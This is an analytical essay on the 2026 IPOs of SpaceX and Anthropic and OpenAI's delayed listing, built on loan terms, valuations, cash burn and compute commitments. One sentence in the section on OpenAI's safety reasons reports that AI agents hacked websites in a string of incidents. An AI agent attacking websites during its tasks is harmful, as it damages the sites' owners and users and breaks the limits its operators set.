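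On 2 March 2026, SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term money, and used it to repay the $17.5 billion that X and xAI owed. Goldman Sachs led the lenders, according to Octus, and the other banks included Bank of America, Citi, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley.

The interest rate was 4.58% at the end of March, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*. A year's interest at that rate would be about $0.9 billion, less than half of what X and xAI had been paying on a smaller debt. The terms of the old loans and bonds imply early-repayment penalties of roughly $0.7 billion, which the interest savings would cover in about seven months.

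Lenders accepted the lower rate because SpaceX now stood behind the debt. Its main obligations, as SpaceX sets them out, were:

- It had to repay the loan by September 2027, or by March 2028 if it paid for two extensions.
- If it went public, it had to put the net proceeds towards any balance still outstanding within six months of receiving them. Money from certain new borrowing also had to go towards the loan.
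- It could not move Starlink's assets out of the group.
- It had to keep its debt, minus 85% of its unrestricted cash, at or below 3.75 times its yearly earnings. The limit was slightly higher after a large acquisition.

The last condition made it difficult to pay for AI with debt alone. SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA in the year to March 2026 was $6.0 billion, which would put the limit at about $22 billion. Its debt minus 85% of its cash was already almost $16 billion, and another quarter like the first would have added nearly $8 billion. SpaceX might have stayed under the limit for one more quarter if the lenders counted its securities as cash. Earnings as defined in the loan may also be higher than adjusted EBITDA, and rent from Anthropic would soon raise them. Still, SpaceX could not have kept borrowing at this pace for long without much higher earnings or new money from shareholders.

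Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026) reported in April that SpaceX might have to repay the loan with money from its IPO. Instead, SpaceX repaid it by selling bonds soon after listing, so it could keep the IPO money for new spending. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) reported plans for a $20 billion bond sale, but SpaceX sold $25 billion, according to Outlook Business. The bonds carried interest rates between 5.35% and 6.65%.

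### The terms of the IPO

SpaceX made its S-1 public on 20 May, as Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reported. On 11 June, the company confirmed the price of $135 a share in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). At that price, the 555,555,555 shares on offer, all of them primary shares, raised $75 billion.

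The underwriters also exercised in full their option to buy 83,333,333 more shares at the same price, bringing the total to $86.2 billion. The company's announcement, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), lists gross proceeds of $85.7 billion, but in the S-1 that figure is net of fees and expenses.

Without the option, SpaceX would have 13.08 billion shares after the IPO. The valuation and its multiple of 2025 revenue are therefore:

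valuation = 13.08 billion shares × $135 = $1.77 trillion

multiple = $1,766 billion ÷ $18.7 billion = about 95

GovCon Wire's *SpaceX Raises $75B in Record Initial Public Offering* gives the same valuation, citing Reuters. The multiple was more than twice OpenAI's, which PitchBook had calculated at 42 times annual revenue in OpenAI's private round. SpaceX's share count includes 1.3 billion shares that Musk keeps only if the company meets certain goals, such as establishing a city of a million people on Mars. Excluding those shares lowers the multiple to 85, still far above OpenAI's.

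The IPO was a cheap way for SpaceX to raise money. New investors paid $75 billion for 4.2% of the company. At the merger's $1.25 trillion valuation of the combined company, SpaceX would have had to sell about 5.7% to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders, including Musk, had paid an average of $6.48 a share, so the new investors contributed 48% of all the money paid for the company's shares.

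SpaceX planned to spend the proceeds on AI compute, rockets and launch sites, and more satellites, with anything left over for general purposes. It listed AI compute first but gave no amounts, and it reserved the right to change its plans. If it split the $85.7 billion the way it split its capital expenditure in 2025, about $53 billion would go to AI. With the split from early 2026, about $65 billion would go to AI.

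### Whether SpaceX would have listed anyway

SpaceX planned to list before it acquired xAI. Bloomberg and The Economist both wrote about the plan in December 2025, at least a month before the acquisition. On 13 January, SpaceX's board granted Musk shares that depended partly on the company's market capitalisation, a measure normally used for listed companies. SpaceX is therefore unlikely to have decided to list only because it had taken on xAI's costs.

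The dates can't rule out that xAI was part of the plan from the start. Musk controlled both companies and may have had the merger in mind before he announced it. But SpaceX also needed money for other large plans. In September 2025 it had agreed to buy radio spectrum from EchoStar, a telecoms company, for what became $19.6 billion, including up to $8.5 billion in cash. It was also spending $3 billion a year on developing Starship.

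These plans better explain SpaceX's decision to list than the size of its IPO. The $86 billion in proceeds would have paid for almost eleven years of capital expenditure on rockets and satellites at the 2025 level, and the cash for EchoStar was only a tenth of the proceeds. SpaceX might have used the money to speed up Starship or Starlink greatly, but it is hard to see why it would have needed so much at once without AI.

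Orbital data centres fit both explanations. SpaceX wanted to launch solar-powered satellites carrying AI chips, and eventually to add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit every year. A rocket company could have listed to pay for this without owning xAI, but it would still have been raising money for compute. The plan depended on technology SpaceX had not yet developed, and the company warned that it might never be commercially viable. The sharp rise in AI spending in early 2026 was for data centres on the ground.

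SpaceX intended to keep increasing that spending "as quickly as we are able to deploy power and compute" and expected to pay for it with the debt and equity available to a public company. So xAI's needs gave SpaceX a reason to raise much more money when it listed, though they probably did not cause it to list. Merging with a company that was already preparing an IPO was also much easier for xAI than listing alone with a $6.4 billion loss and $3.2 billion of revenue, mostly from X.

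## Why Anthropic listed while it still had cash

When SpaceX filed to go public, it had less than eight months of cash and securities left at the rate it was using cash in early 2026. Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's count, still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Its operations also brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. It still sold new shares for almost $118 billion in November.

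### How much cash Anthropic had

Tully, who read the same S-1 as Mowshowitz, put Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. That is most likely the figure for 30 June, the last date covered by full accounts in the October S-1. The filing also gave some figures for September, and at the end of that month Anthropic held $132 billion.

Most of the cash Anthropic held in the autumn came from its two private rounds in 2026, which raised $95 billion. Free cash flow in the first half added about $3.4 billion. If investors had paid in full by the end of June, Anthropic started the year with only about $24 billion. The May round closed four days before the company submitted its draft S-1.

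Anthropic held $10 billion less than it had raised, so since 2021 it had spent roughly that much more than customers had paid it. This fits fairly well with its accounts, which show operating losses of about $8 billion in 2025 and $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

### Revenue, costs and operating profit

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), and rose to $4.6 billion in 2025. In 2026 it took in more than that every quarter. The table uses figures from Rijo and Tully, with the first quarter and other costs calculated by subtraction. Columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

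| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Other costs | $3.0bn | $5.0bn | $7.6bn |
| Operating result | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |

Anthropic's other costs in the first half included more than $3 billion for marketing (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*).

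The third-quarter loss had two main causes, according to the amended prospectus. One was the $5.0 billion of compute that Anthropic bought at short notice. The other was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $0.7 billion for the first half but still collected $3.93 billion in cash from operations. Half of the difference came from other non-cash costs, such as paying staff in shares. Without those costs, the loss becomes a profit of $1.62 billion. The rest probably came from interest on its cash and from timing, since some customers pay in advance and some bills arrive late.

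### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, far larger than anything in the table. Of that, $72.4 billion came from changes in the value of financing instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). Tully and Garfinkle both trace the loss mainly to convertible notes. About $7.7 billion came from other items outside operations.

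A small example shows how a rising share price can produce such a loss:

1. A company borrows $10 million by selling notes that convert into 1 million shares. Its shares are worth $10 each, so the notes are worth $10 million.
2. New investors then pay $30 a share. The notes are now worth $30 million, because their holders can swap them for shares worth that much.
3. The company carries the notes in its accounts at their current value. What it owes has gone up by $20 million, so it reports a $20 million loss. It has paid nobody anything.
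4. The holders convert. The company issues 1 million shares, and the $30 million debt disappears.

If the company had sold 1 million ordinary shares for $10 each at the start, it would have received the same cash and ended up with the same shareholders, but it would never have reported a loss. The noteholders' $20 million gain came at the expense of the other shareholders, who would have done better if the company had waited and sold fewer shares at $30.

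Anthropic's valuation rose about 2.4-fold, from $380 billion after the February round to $900 billion just before the May investment. If its notes gained value at the same rate, notes worth $53 billion in February would have produced a loss of about $72 billion. The same effect probably explains most of the $42 billion net loss in 2025, when the operating loss was about $8 billion.

Garfinkle wrote that Anthropic was "losing money nonetheless". It did make an operating loss over the half-year, but not in the second quarter, and it was not losing cash. The net loss is almost no guide to whether Anthropic needed to list, since it was so large because investors had become much more willing to pay for the company's shares.

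### From the draft to the first day of trading

The listing took less than six months:

- On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft S-1 confidentially. It said that this gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions and other factors.
- On 26 October it published the S-1, with the price and the number of shares left blank.
- On 2 November it added accounts for the third quarter.
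- On 10 November it proposed to sell 825 million shares, including those of existing holders, at $70 to $78 each.
- On 18 November it set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million. Trading began the next day.

Anthropic announced its price range on the fifteenth day after its S-1 became public, as soon as the compulsory wait before the road show ended. The day before, an Anthropic representative had emailed banks a version with about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80, then withdrawn the figures as incorrect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) recounts the episode from reports by Reuters and The Information, which blamed outside lawyers for sending the wrong documents.

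Some critics suspected that Anthropic had left third-quarter results out of the October S-1 to hide slower growth. Mowshowitz thought this unrealistic, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, which was hardly enough time to prepare full accounts to the required standard. He expected the results in the next amendment, and they arrived a week later, more than two weeks before investors had to decide whether to buy shares.

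### How much money went to Anthropic

Most reports give a figure of $81 billion, which covers only the 980 million shares sold at $83 each ($81.3 billion). Anthropic (2026) announced two further sales when the offering closed on 20 November. The underwriters used their option to buy 147 million more shares, and seven technology companies bought another 313 million in a private sale at the same price.

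| Sale | Shares | Amount | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the original offering | 956m | $79.4bn | Anthropic |
| Existing holders' shares | 24m | $2.0bn | The holders |
| Underwriters' option | 147m | $12.2bn | Anthropic |
| Private sale | 313m | $26.0bn | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440m | $119.5bn | $117.6bn to Anthropic |

These amounts are before fees. Even without the private sale, the IPO raised $93.5 billion in all, compared with $86.2 billion for SpaceX.

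The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker. All of them sell Anthropic compute or make chips or parts for it. They received non-voting shares. Amazon did not take part, although it is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers and already owned nearly 15% of the company, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026).

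Suppliers provided 22% of the new money, so the listing did not end Anthropic's circular finance. In the May round, the large cloud companies alone had provided 23%, and three memory chip makers had added an undisclosed amount. But the IPO brought in far more money from investors who sell Anthropic nothing. Such investors supplied at most $50 billion in May, while in November the company received $91.6 billion through the public offering.

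Part of the money from the IPO came from people who could not easily have joined a private round. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). If they took the full 20% of the original 980 million shares, they paid about $16 billion. In March, OpenAI had raised a little over $3 billion from individuals through their banks, so private companies can also reach such investors, but apparently for much smaller sums.

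### Why the reported valuations differ

Before Anthropic set the final price, published valuations ranged from about $1 trillion to $1.45 trillion, though all used the same or a similar price range. Bot Mutiny, a small blog that worked through the share counts in the November filing, found that the valuation depends mostly on which shares one counts. The table applies its counts to the final price and adds the 302 million extra shares Anthropic sold after enlarging the offering.

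| Shares included | Number | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares outstanding under the 10 November plan | 13.09bn | $1.09tn |
| The same, with the extra shares | 13.39bn | $1.11tn |
| The same, with staff options and promised shares | 16.24bn | $1.35tn |
| Shares implied by the reported valuation | 18.07bn | $1.50tn |

Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios, explains that the $1.5 trillion figure is a fully diluted valuation. Even with staff options and promised shares included, the share count is 1.8 billion short of what that valuation implies. The private sale could account for 0.3 billion of the missing shares, if the filing's count left it out, and the rest probably come from convertible securities or shares set aside for future awards.

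Valuations in private rounds normally include staff options, so May's $965 billion is better compared with one of the two larger figures than with $1.11 trillion. The larger figures imply that Anthropic's value rose by 40% to 55% in less than six months, whereas $1.11 trillion would imply a rise of only 15%.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Three days after the draft went to the SEC, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gave the explanation that Axios and The Economist had predicted. She told a Bloomberg conference that training models and serving customers carries "a really big upfront cost". She guessed that frontier companies would need access to capital, and she thought the public market was "very well suited to that" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*, 2026).

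This is the most direct statement from any of the three developers that compute costs lead to listings. But she was talking about frontier companies in general and called it a guess. A company about to sell shares also has a strong incentive to say that the money will pay for growth, because that sounds much more attractive to new investors than saying that existing ones want to sell.

The prospectus fits her account. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, quotes its warning about investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". Mowshowitz reads the business plan as mainly a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, on the premise that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On that view, the company can never be sure it has enough compute.

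Anthropic's actions are better evidence of why it listed than its stated uses for the money. When Anthropic (2026) announced the May round, it said the $65 billion would go to safety research, more compute and the expansion of its products. By September it still had more cash than the entire round had raised. The IPO money went into the same accounts, so nobody can tell which funds later pay for chips.

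### Compute bills after 2027

Anthropic did not need the proceeds of the listing for 2026, and probably not for 2027. Its heaviest commitments fall between October 2027 and the end of 2030. One test of its need for money is how long its cash would have lasted if annual revenue had levelled off at about $68 billion after the third quarter of 2026.

Based on the earlier estimates of its costs, Anthropic would have been short $24 billion in the year to September 2027 and about $90 billion a year after that.

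| | Without the new money | With the new money |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of September 2026, plus any new money | $132bn | $250bn |
| Left after the year to September 2027 | $108bn | $226bn |
| How long the rest lasts at $90bn a year | 14 months | 30 months |
| When the cash runs out | End of 2028 | Spring 2030 |

In this scenario, the IPO and the private sale make Anthropic's cash last about 16 months longer. The calculation ignores fees, interest and any contracts Anthropic could cancel, and it spreads the bills evenly over the later years. Zero growth is a harsh assumption for a company whose revenue had grown by 47% in the latest quarter. But Anthropic had signed contracts it could not easily leave, and the IPO allowed it to withstand weak revenue for much longer.

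Raising such money before it is needed also makes sense. If revenue did stall in 2028, investors would see it in the accounts, and Anthropic would have to sell shares at a low price just when it needed to raise the most money. Google's funding, which depends partly on revenue targets, might shrink at the same time.

Compute costs explain why a company with $132 billion would want more money better than they explain why it would raise that money on the stock market. Anthropic had raised $65 billion privately in May without apparent difficulty, and $26 billion of the money it raised in November was also private. It is unclear whether private investors would have supplied the remaining $91.6 billion. OpenAI's $122 billion round suggests that sums of this size were possible, but that round depended on three large companies, and part of the money came with conditions. Anthropic received the cash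 from its public offering within two days of pricing, with no revenue targets attached. Compute costs made a listing more attractive, but they did not force Anthropic to list.

### Employees who wanted to sell

The offering seems to be weak evidence that insiders wanted to cash out. Existing holders sold $2.0 billion of shares, about 2% of the IPO and well below the roughly $6 billion planned for February's tender offer.

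Dina reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, without the usual wait. The November filing lists options and promised shares covering about 2.85 billion shares, worth $236 billion at the IPO price before subtracting the cost to staff of exercising the options. A tenth of that would be $24 billion. The amount staff could sell may have been much smaller, because many of these shares had not yet vested, or larger, because employees also owned ordinary shares. Even a quarter of the $24 billion would match the February tender offer.

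A tender offer this large would have been hard to organise every year, and the value of staff shares had more than doubled since February. Early backers had a similar problem. Garfinkle counted at least 100 venture capital firms among the shareholders, none of which seemed to own more than 5%.

Staff and early investors' desire to sell their shares is a good explanation for why Anthropic would choose a listing over another private round, but not for why it sold more than a billion new shares. If the aim had only been to let them sell, Anthropic could have avoided diluting shareholders by using a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading without the company having to issue new ones.

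### The race with OpenAI

In June, many people saw the listings as a race. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, described a three-way contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. Daniela Amodei declined to comment when asked whether Anthropic wanted to be the first AI company to list. Axios wrote that Anthropic's business customers had put it ahead of both rivals in the AI race itself, but that the lead "could be fleeting". A company in that position might well want to sell shares while it is still ahead.

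The dates don't support the idea that Anthropic listed only to beat its rivals to market. SpaceX, which included xAI, had already listed. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI, more than a month before Anthropic published its S-1. If Anthropic had only wanted to beat OpenAI, it could then have waited for calmer markets, but it carried on.

Rivalry with OpenAI may have made Anthropic keener to finish in 2026, though it can hardly be the main reason for listing. By October, according to Parekh, observers expected OpenAI to list in 2027, and such a large offering would compete with Anthropic's for the same investors' money. Axios expected most large institutions to buy shares in all the big AI companies, which would limit the effect of this competition, but it added that momentum counts "at the margins". Anthropic's momentum was already weaker. Its quarterly revenue growth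 had dropped from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz wrote that the company had struggled relative to OpenAI over the summer.

### The state of the market

If Anthropic was trying to list when its expected valuation was highest, it listed too late. Investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion in August, but by late October they expected $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Krudy described volatile markets in the weeks before the IPO and quoted fund managers including Will Hobbs of Brooks Macdonald, who found the valuation "too rich for our tastes".

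Anthropic could have used these conditions as a reason to wait, since it had made the listing depend on them in June and had plenty of cash. Its decision to go ahead suggests that it either valued the money and the public shares more than a better price, or feared that prices would fall further. Either motive is consistent with preparing for the bills it would face from 2028 on.

The market was still favourable compared with the spring. Anthropic would have had to give new investors about 11% of the company to raise $117.6 billion at May's valuation. It gave up 8% to 9% to raise the same amount at a fully diluted valuation of $1.35 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

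Anthropic did not set its IPO price as high as it could have. Dina noted that before trading opened, futures traders were expecting the shares to gain 25% on the first day. If those traders were right, Anthropic gave up about $23 billion on the shares it sold in the IPO. Companies often accept some discount to make sure an offering succeeds, but a company desperate for cash would have found this one very hard to accept.

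Anthropic did take advantage of the demand to raise more money than it had planned. Under the plan of 10 November, it would have raised at most $62.5 billion from the public. At $83 a share, it could have raised that by selling 753 million shares, fewer than it had planned, but it sold 1.1 billion. A company that needs a fixed amount would normally sell fewer shares when the price rises, because that dilutes its owners less. Anthropic seems to have been willing to take as much money as investors offered on good terms, either because it saw no clear limit to the compute it might want or because it doubted that the terms would last.

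## Why OpenAI filed to list and then waited

Anthropic listed while OpenAI waited, but if compute costs forced AI developers to list, OpenAI should have gone first. It had the largest announced compute plan of the three companies. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) points out that OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly 24 times Anthropic's.

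OpenAI may have waited because it could still raise enough money privately. Or it may have wanted public money but not at the price investors would pay for a company with such large losses. In that case, high costs delayed its listing rather than hastening it.

### From nonprofit to draft S-1

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Few public shareholders would have wanted shares with capped returns. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which can issue ordinary shares. Its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit kept control and about a quarter of the shares.

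Reuters reported almost immediately that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, twice its private valuation at the time. According to its sources, OpenAI might file in the second half of 2026, and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told associates she was aiming for a 2027 listing.

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, was suing the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. Selling shares to the public would have been hard while a court might undo OpenAI's corporate structure. A jury rejected his suit in May 2026, and on 8 June OpenAI confirmed that it had submitted its draft S-1. The verdict probably removed an obstacle to listing, but an S-1 takes months to prepare, so OpenAI must have started before the verdict.

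OpenAI immediately played down the filing. eMarketer's *As AI giants race to IPO, marketers may face a new era* reported that the company said some things were "easier as a private company".

### How far the date moved

Reports of a delay appeared within three weeks. According to Ma, the New York Times reported on 25 June that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027, mainly because SpaceX's shares had jumped after its IPO and then quickly tumbled. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) added that Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a $1 trillion valuation. Other reports said advisers were concerned about OpenAI's finances.

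Some of OpenAI's backers had been counting on an early listing. SoftBank expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, and its own shares fell by as much as 13%. Early investors' wish to sell may help explain Anthropic's listing, but it was evidently not the deciding factor at OpenAI.

In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Altman's interview with Fortune, published on 12 September, was the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026, as Estrada (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

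| Date | Who | Expected listing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Friar, according to Reuters' sources | 2027 |
| June 2026 | Press reports | As late as 2027 |
| 19 August | Friar, to staff | 2027, if not sooner |
| 12 September | Altman, in Fortune | Not 2026 |
| 4 November | Brockman, at a conference | Ready in 2027 |
| 1 December | Financial Times' sources | First half of 2027 |

The listing date moved less than the headlines suggest. Friar seems to have had 2027 in mind from the start, and the June filing made a 2026 listing look more likely than it was. The latest date, the first half of 2027, is the early part of the range Friar gave in August, though Radar Digital describes it as another postponement.

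### Which reasons hold up

OpenAI's remark about things that are easier as a private company is too general to test. The reported reasons are more specific.

Altman's wish for a $1 trillion valuation is plausible, since OpenAI's latest private valuation, in June, was $852 billion. But waiting for the higher valuation would have gained existing shareholders little. If OpenAI had sold $60 billion of new shares, buyers would have received 7% of the company at a valuation of $852 billion, or 6% at $1 trillion, counting the new money in both valuations. The difference is about 1% of the company, or $10 billion. A company that badly needed $60 billion would probably not have waited for that.

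Price also stopped being an obstacle, at least for private fundraising. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that by mid-September investors had offered money at a $1.2 trillion valuation and OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. Yet Altman had just ruled out a 2026 listing, so either he now wanted a higher price or price had never been his main reason for waiting.

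SpaceX's falling shares gave OpenAI a good reason to hesitate in June. They don't explain as well why it waited through the autumn, because Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November, when investors had also turned against AI companies.

Altman attributed the delay to safety. He told Fortune that OpenAI had a lot to do to meet "what is going to be required for safety and alignment", and that the industry and governments had to work out how to cooperate. "I'm happy to be able to do that as a private company," he said (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

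Safety concerns probably did not start the delay, though they may have ended any remaining chance of a listing in 2026. AI agents had hacked websites in a string of incidents, and in the week of the interview a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. But the June reports of a delay and Friar's August statement came before that week's alarm.

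Safety is still a decent argument for waiting. Altman said OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels of capability, and that it needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". A pause soon after an IPO would hurt people who had just bought shares expecting fast growth, so a company that thinks it may have to pause has reason to settle that question before it sells shares to the public.

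Two facts weaken this argument. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for slower AI development on the day the interview appeared, and his company listed ten weeks later. Within days, OpenAI was discussing a new private funding round, and private investors would also lose money in a pause, though they are fewer and usually better informed. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it is easier to talk about a future apocalypse than present concerns.

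Outsiders cannot check what OpenAI's advisers told it about its finances, and they know the finances themselves only from figures that journalists obtained after OpenAI gave them to investors.

### Revenue, losses and cash

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50%, from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Bloomberg attributed the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and AI agents. OpenAI had also become less of a consumer business, and Brockman said in November that most of its revenue came from business customers.

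Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $17 billion, but the gap is smaller than it looks because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but it shrank from $1.50 to $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. The $10.9 billion figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Adding that pay gives the $13.5 billion loss that other reports mention.

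When a company must raise money depends more on its cash than on its losses. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026. The table compares that with OpenAI's revenue and its forecasts for 2027.

| | Revenue | Cash used |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13bn | $8bn |
| 2026, forecast | $35bn | $45bn |
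| 2027, forecast | $105bn | $40bn |

OpenAI is expected to use $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion it forecast in February, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. 杨 also reports that OpenAI's revenue forecast has risen by about 16%, or $5 billion. If the earlier revenue forecast also dates from February, OpenAI is spending roughly $25 billion more than it planned then, counting both the extra cash use and the added revenue. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to compute contracts and hardware, including a custom chip and a consumer device.

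Only $3.7 billion of this spending came in the first quarter, which left $41.3 billion for the other three, or an average of nearly $14 billion each. When OpenAI submitted its draft S-1 in June, its cash use for the year may still have looked manageable.

OpenAI's forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 is ambitious. The company told investors that it ended September with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a quarter. It forecasts just under $13 billion for the fourth quarter, so it seems to expect little growth between September and December, unless it is being cautious. To meet its 2027 forecast, it would then have to increase revenue by about 30% in every quarter of that year.

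Annualised figures also need care. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the $50 billion was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month before. But $70 billion a year is $17.5 billion a quarter, far more than OpenAI earned in the third quarter or expects in the fourth. The higher figure was more likely a target than a report of current sales, the kind of question that audited accounts would settle.

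### The private round that fell short

In September, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates leading the round. Sources called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). That description was fair, because OpenAI already had plenty of cash.

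Investors had until Friday 30 October to commit to OpenAI's funding round, and some reduced their share. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its target to $20 billion and planned to approach family offices and wealthy individuals too. OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November.

On 1 December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors more time. One financial adviser said that no wealthy clients had shown interest and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

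Among the three developers, the investors' cutback at OpenAI is the clearest sign that private money might be running out. But $20 billion would have bought only 1.6% of the company, so investors may simply have thought the price was too high. AI shares were also falling sharply when the investors cut back, so public investors were unlikely to offer OpenAI much better terms that week.

Anthropic's listing made a $1.25 trillion valuation for OpenAI harder to defend. That valuation would be about 31 times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's IPO valued it at 22 times its own, and its operating loss was far smaller. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) quotes an investor in both companies who told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

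Two investors also told the newspaper that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved quickly. By December, OpenAI's costs were increasing its need for money and making its shares harder to sell. Anthropic needed outside money less and found it much easier to raise.

### How long OpenAI can wait

OpenAI held more than $100 billion at the end of September, according to 杨, which is plausible. Garfinkle counted over $180 billion from investors, probably including money they had only promised. Subtracting Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the $10 billion SoftBank sent on 1 October and the roughly $38 billion OpenAI had used since the start of 2025 leaves about $97 billion. This does not account for what OpenAI spent before 2025.

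Its cash at the end of 2026 can be estimated as follows:

cash at end of 2026 = $100bn + $10bn from SoftBank + $11bn from the new round − $15bn used in the fourth quarter = $106bn

The $15 billion is an assumption, slightly above the recent quarterly average because spending has been rising.

How long the money lasts depends mostly on revenue. For 2027, OpenAI forecasts $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of cash burn, which together imply about $145 billion of cash spending. The table holds that spending fixed and varies the revenue.

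| Revenue in 2027 | Cash used in 2027 | Left at the end of 2027 | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105bn, as forecast | $40bn | $66bn | End of 2028 |
| $70bn, double that of 2026 | $75bn | $31bn | Mid-2028 |
| $52bn, the pace forecast for late 2026 | $93bn | $13bn | Early 2028 |

After 2027, the first row is based on a July presentation in which OpenAI expected to use $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Subtracting the latest figures for 2026 and 2027 leaves about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030. The other two rows continue at the 2027 rate. This is pessimistic, because OpenAI would probably cut its spending if revenue fell short, and serving fewer customers would cost less.

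OpenAI therefore did not need a listing to pay its bills in 2026, and Altman's remark that the company felt no pressure to list was reasonable in September. But its position was weaker than Anthropic's. By a similar calculation, Anthropic's cash before its IPO would have lasted until the end of 2028 with no revenue growth, while OpenAI's would last that long only if its revenue tripled in 2027.

A sensible company raises money before its cash runs out. If OpenAI wants to keep enough cash to cover a year's needs, it must raise more by about the end of 2027 under its own forecasts, or by about June 2027 if revenue only doubles. The cost argument therefore explains a listing in 2027 much better than one in 2026.

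Other sources of money would not delay this for long. The $9 billion missing from the private round would pay for less than two months at the rate expected after 2027. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no rating from the major credit agencies. Amazon's $35 billion would last about six months but might not arrive without a listing.

On its own forecasts, OpenAI would need about $127 billion more to reach the end of 2030, or $92 billion if Amazon pays. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed, including the private sale to its suppliers.

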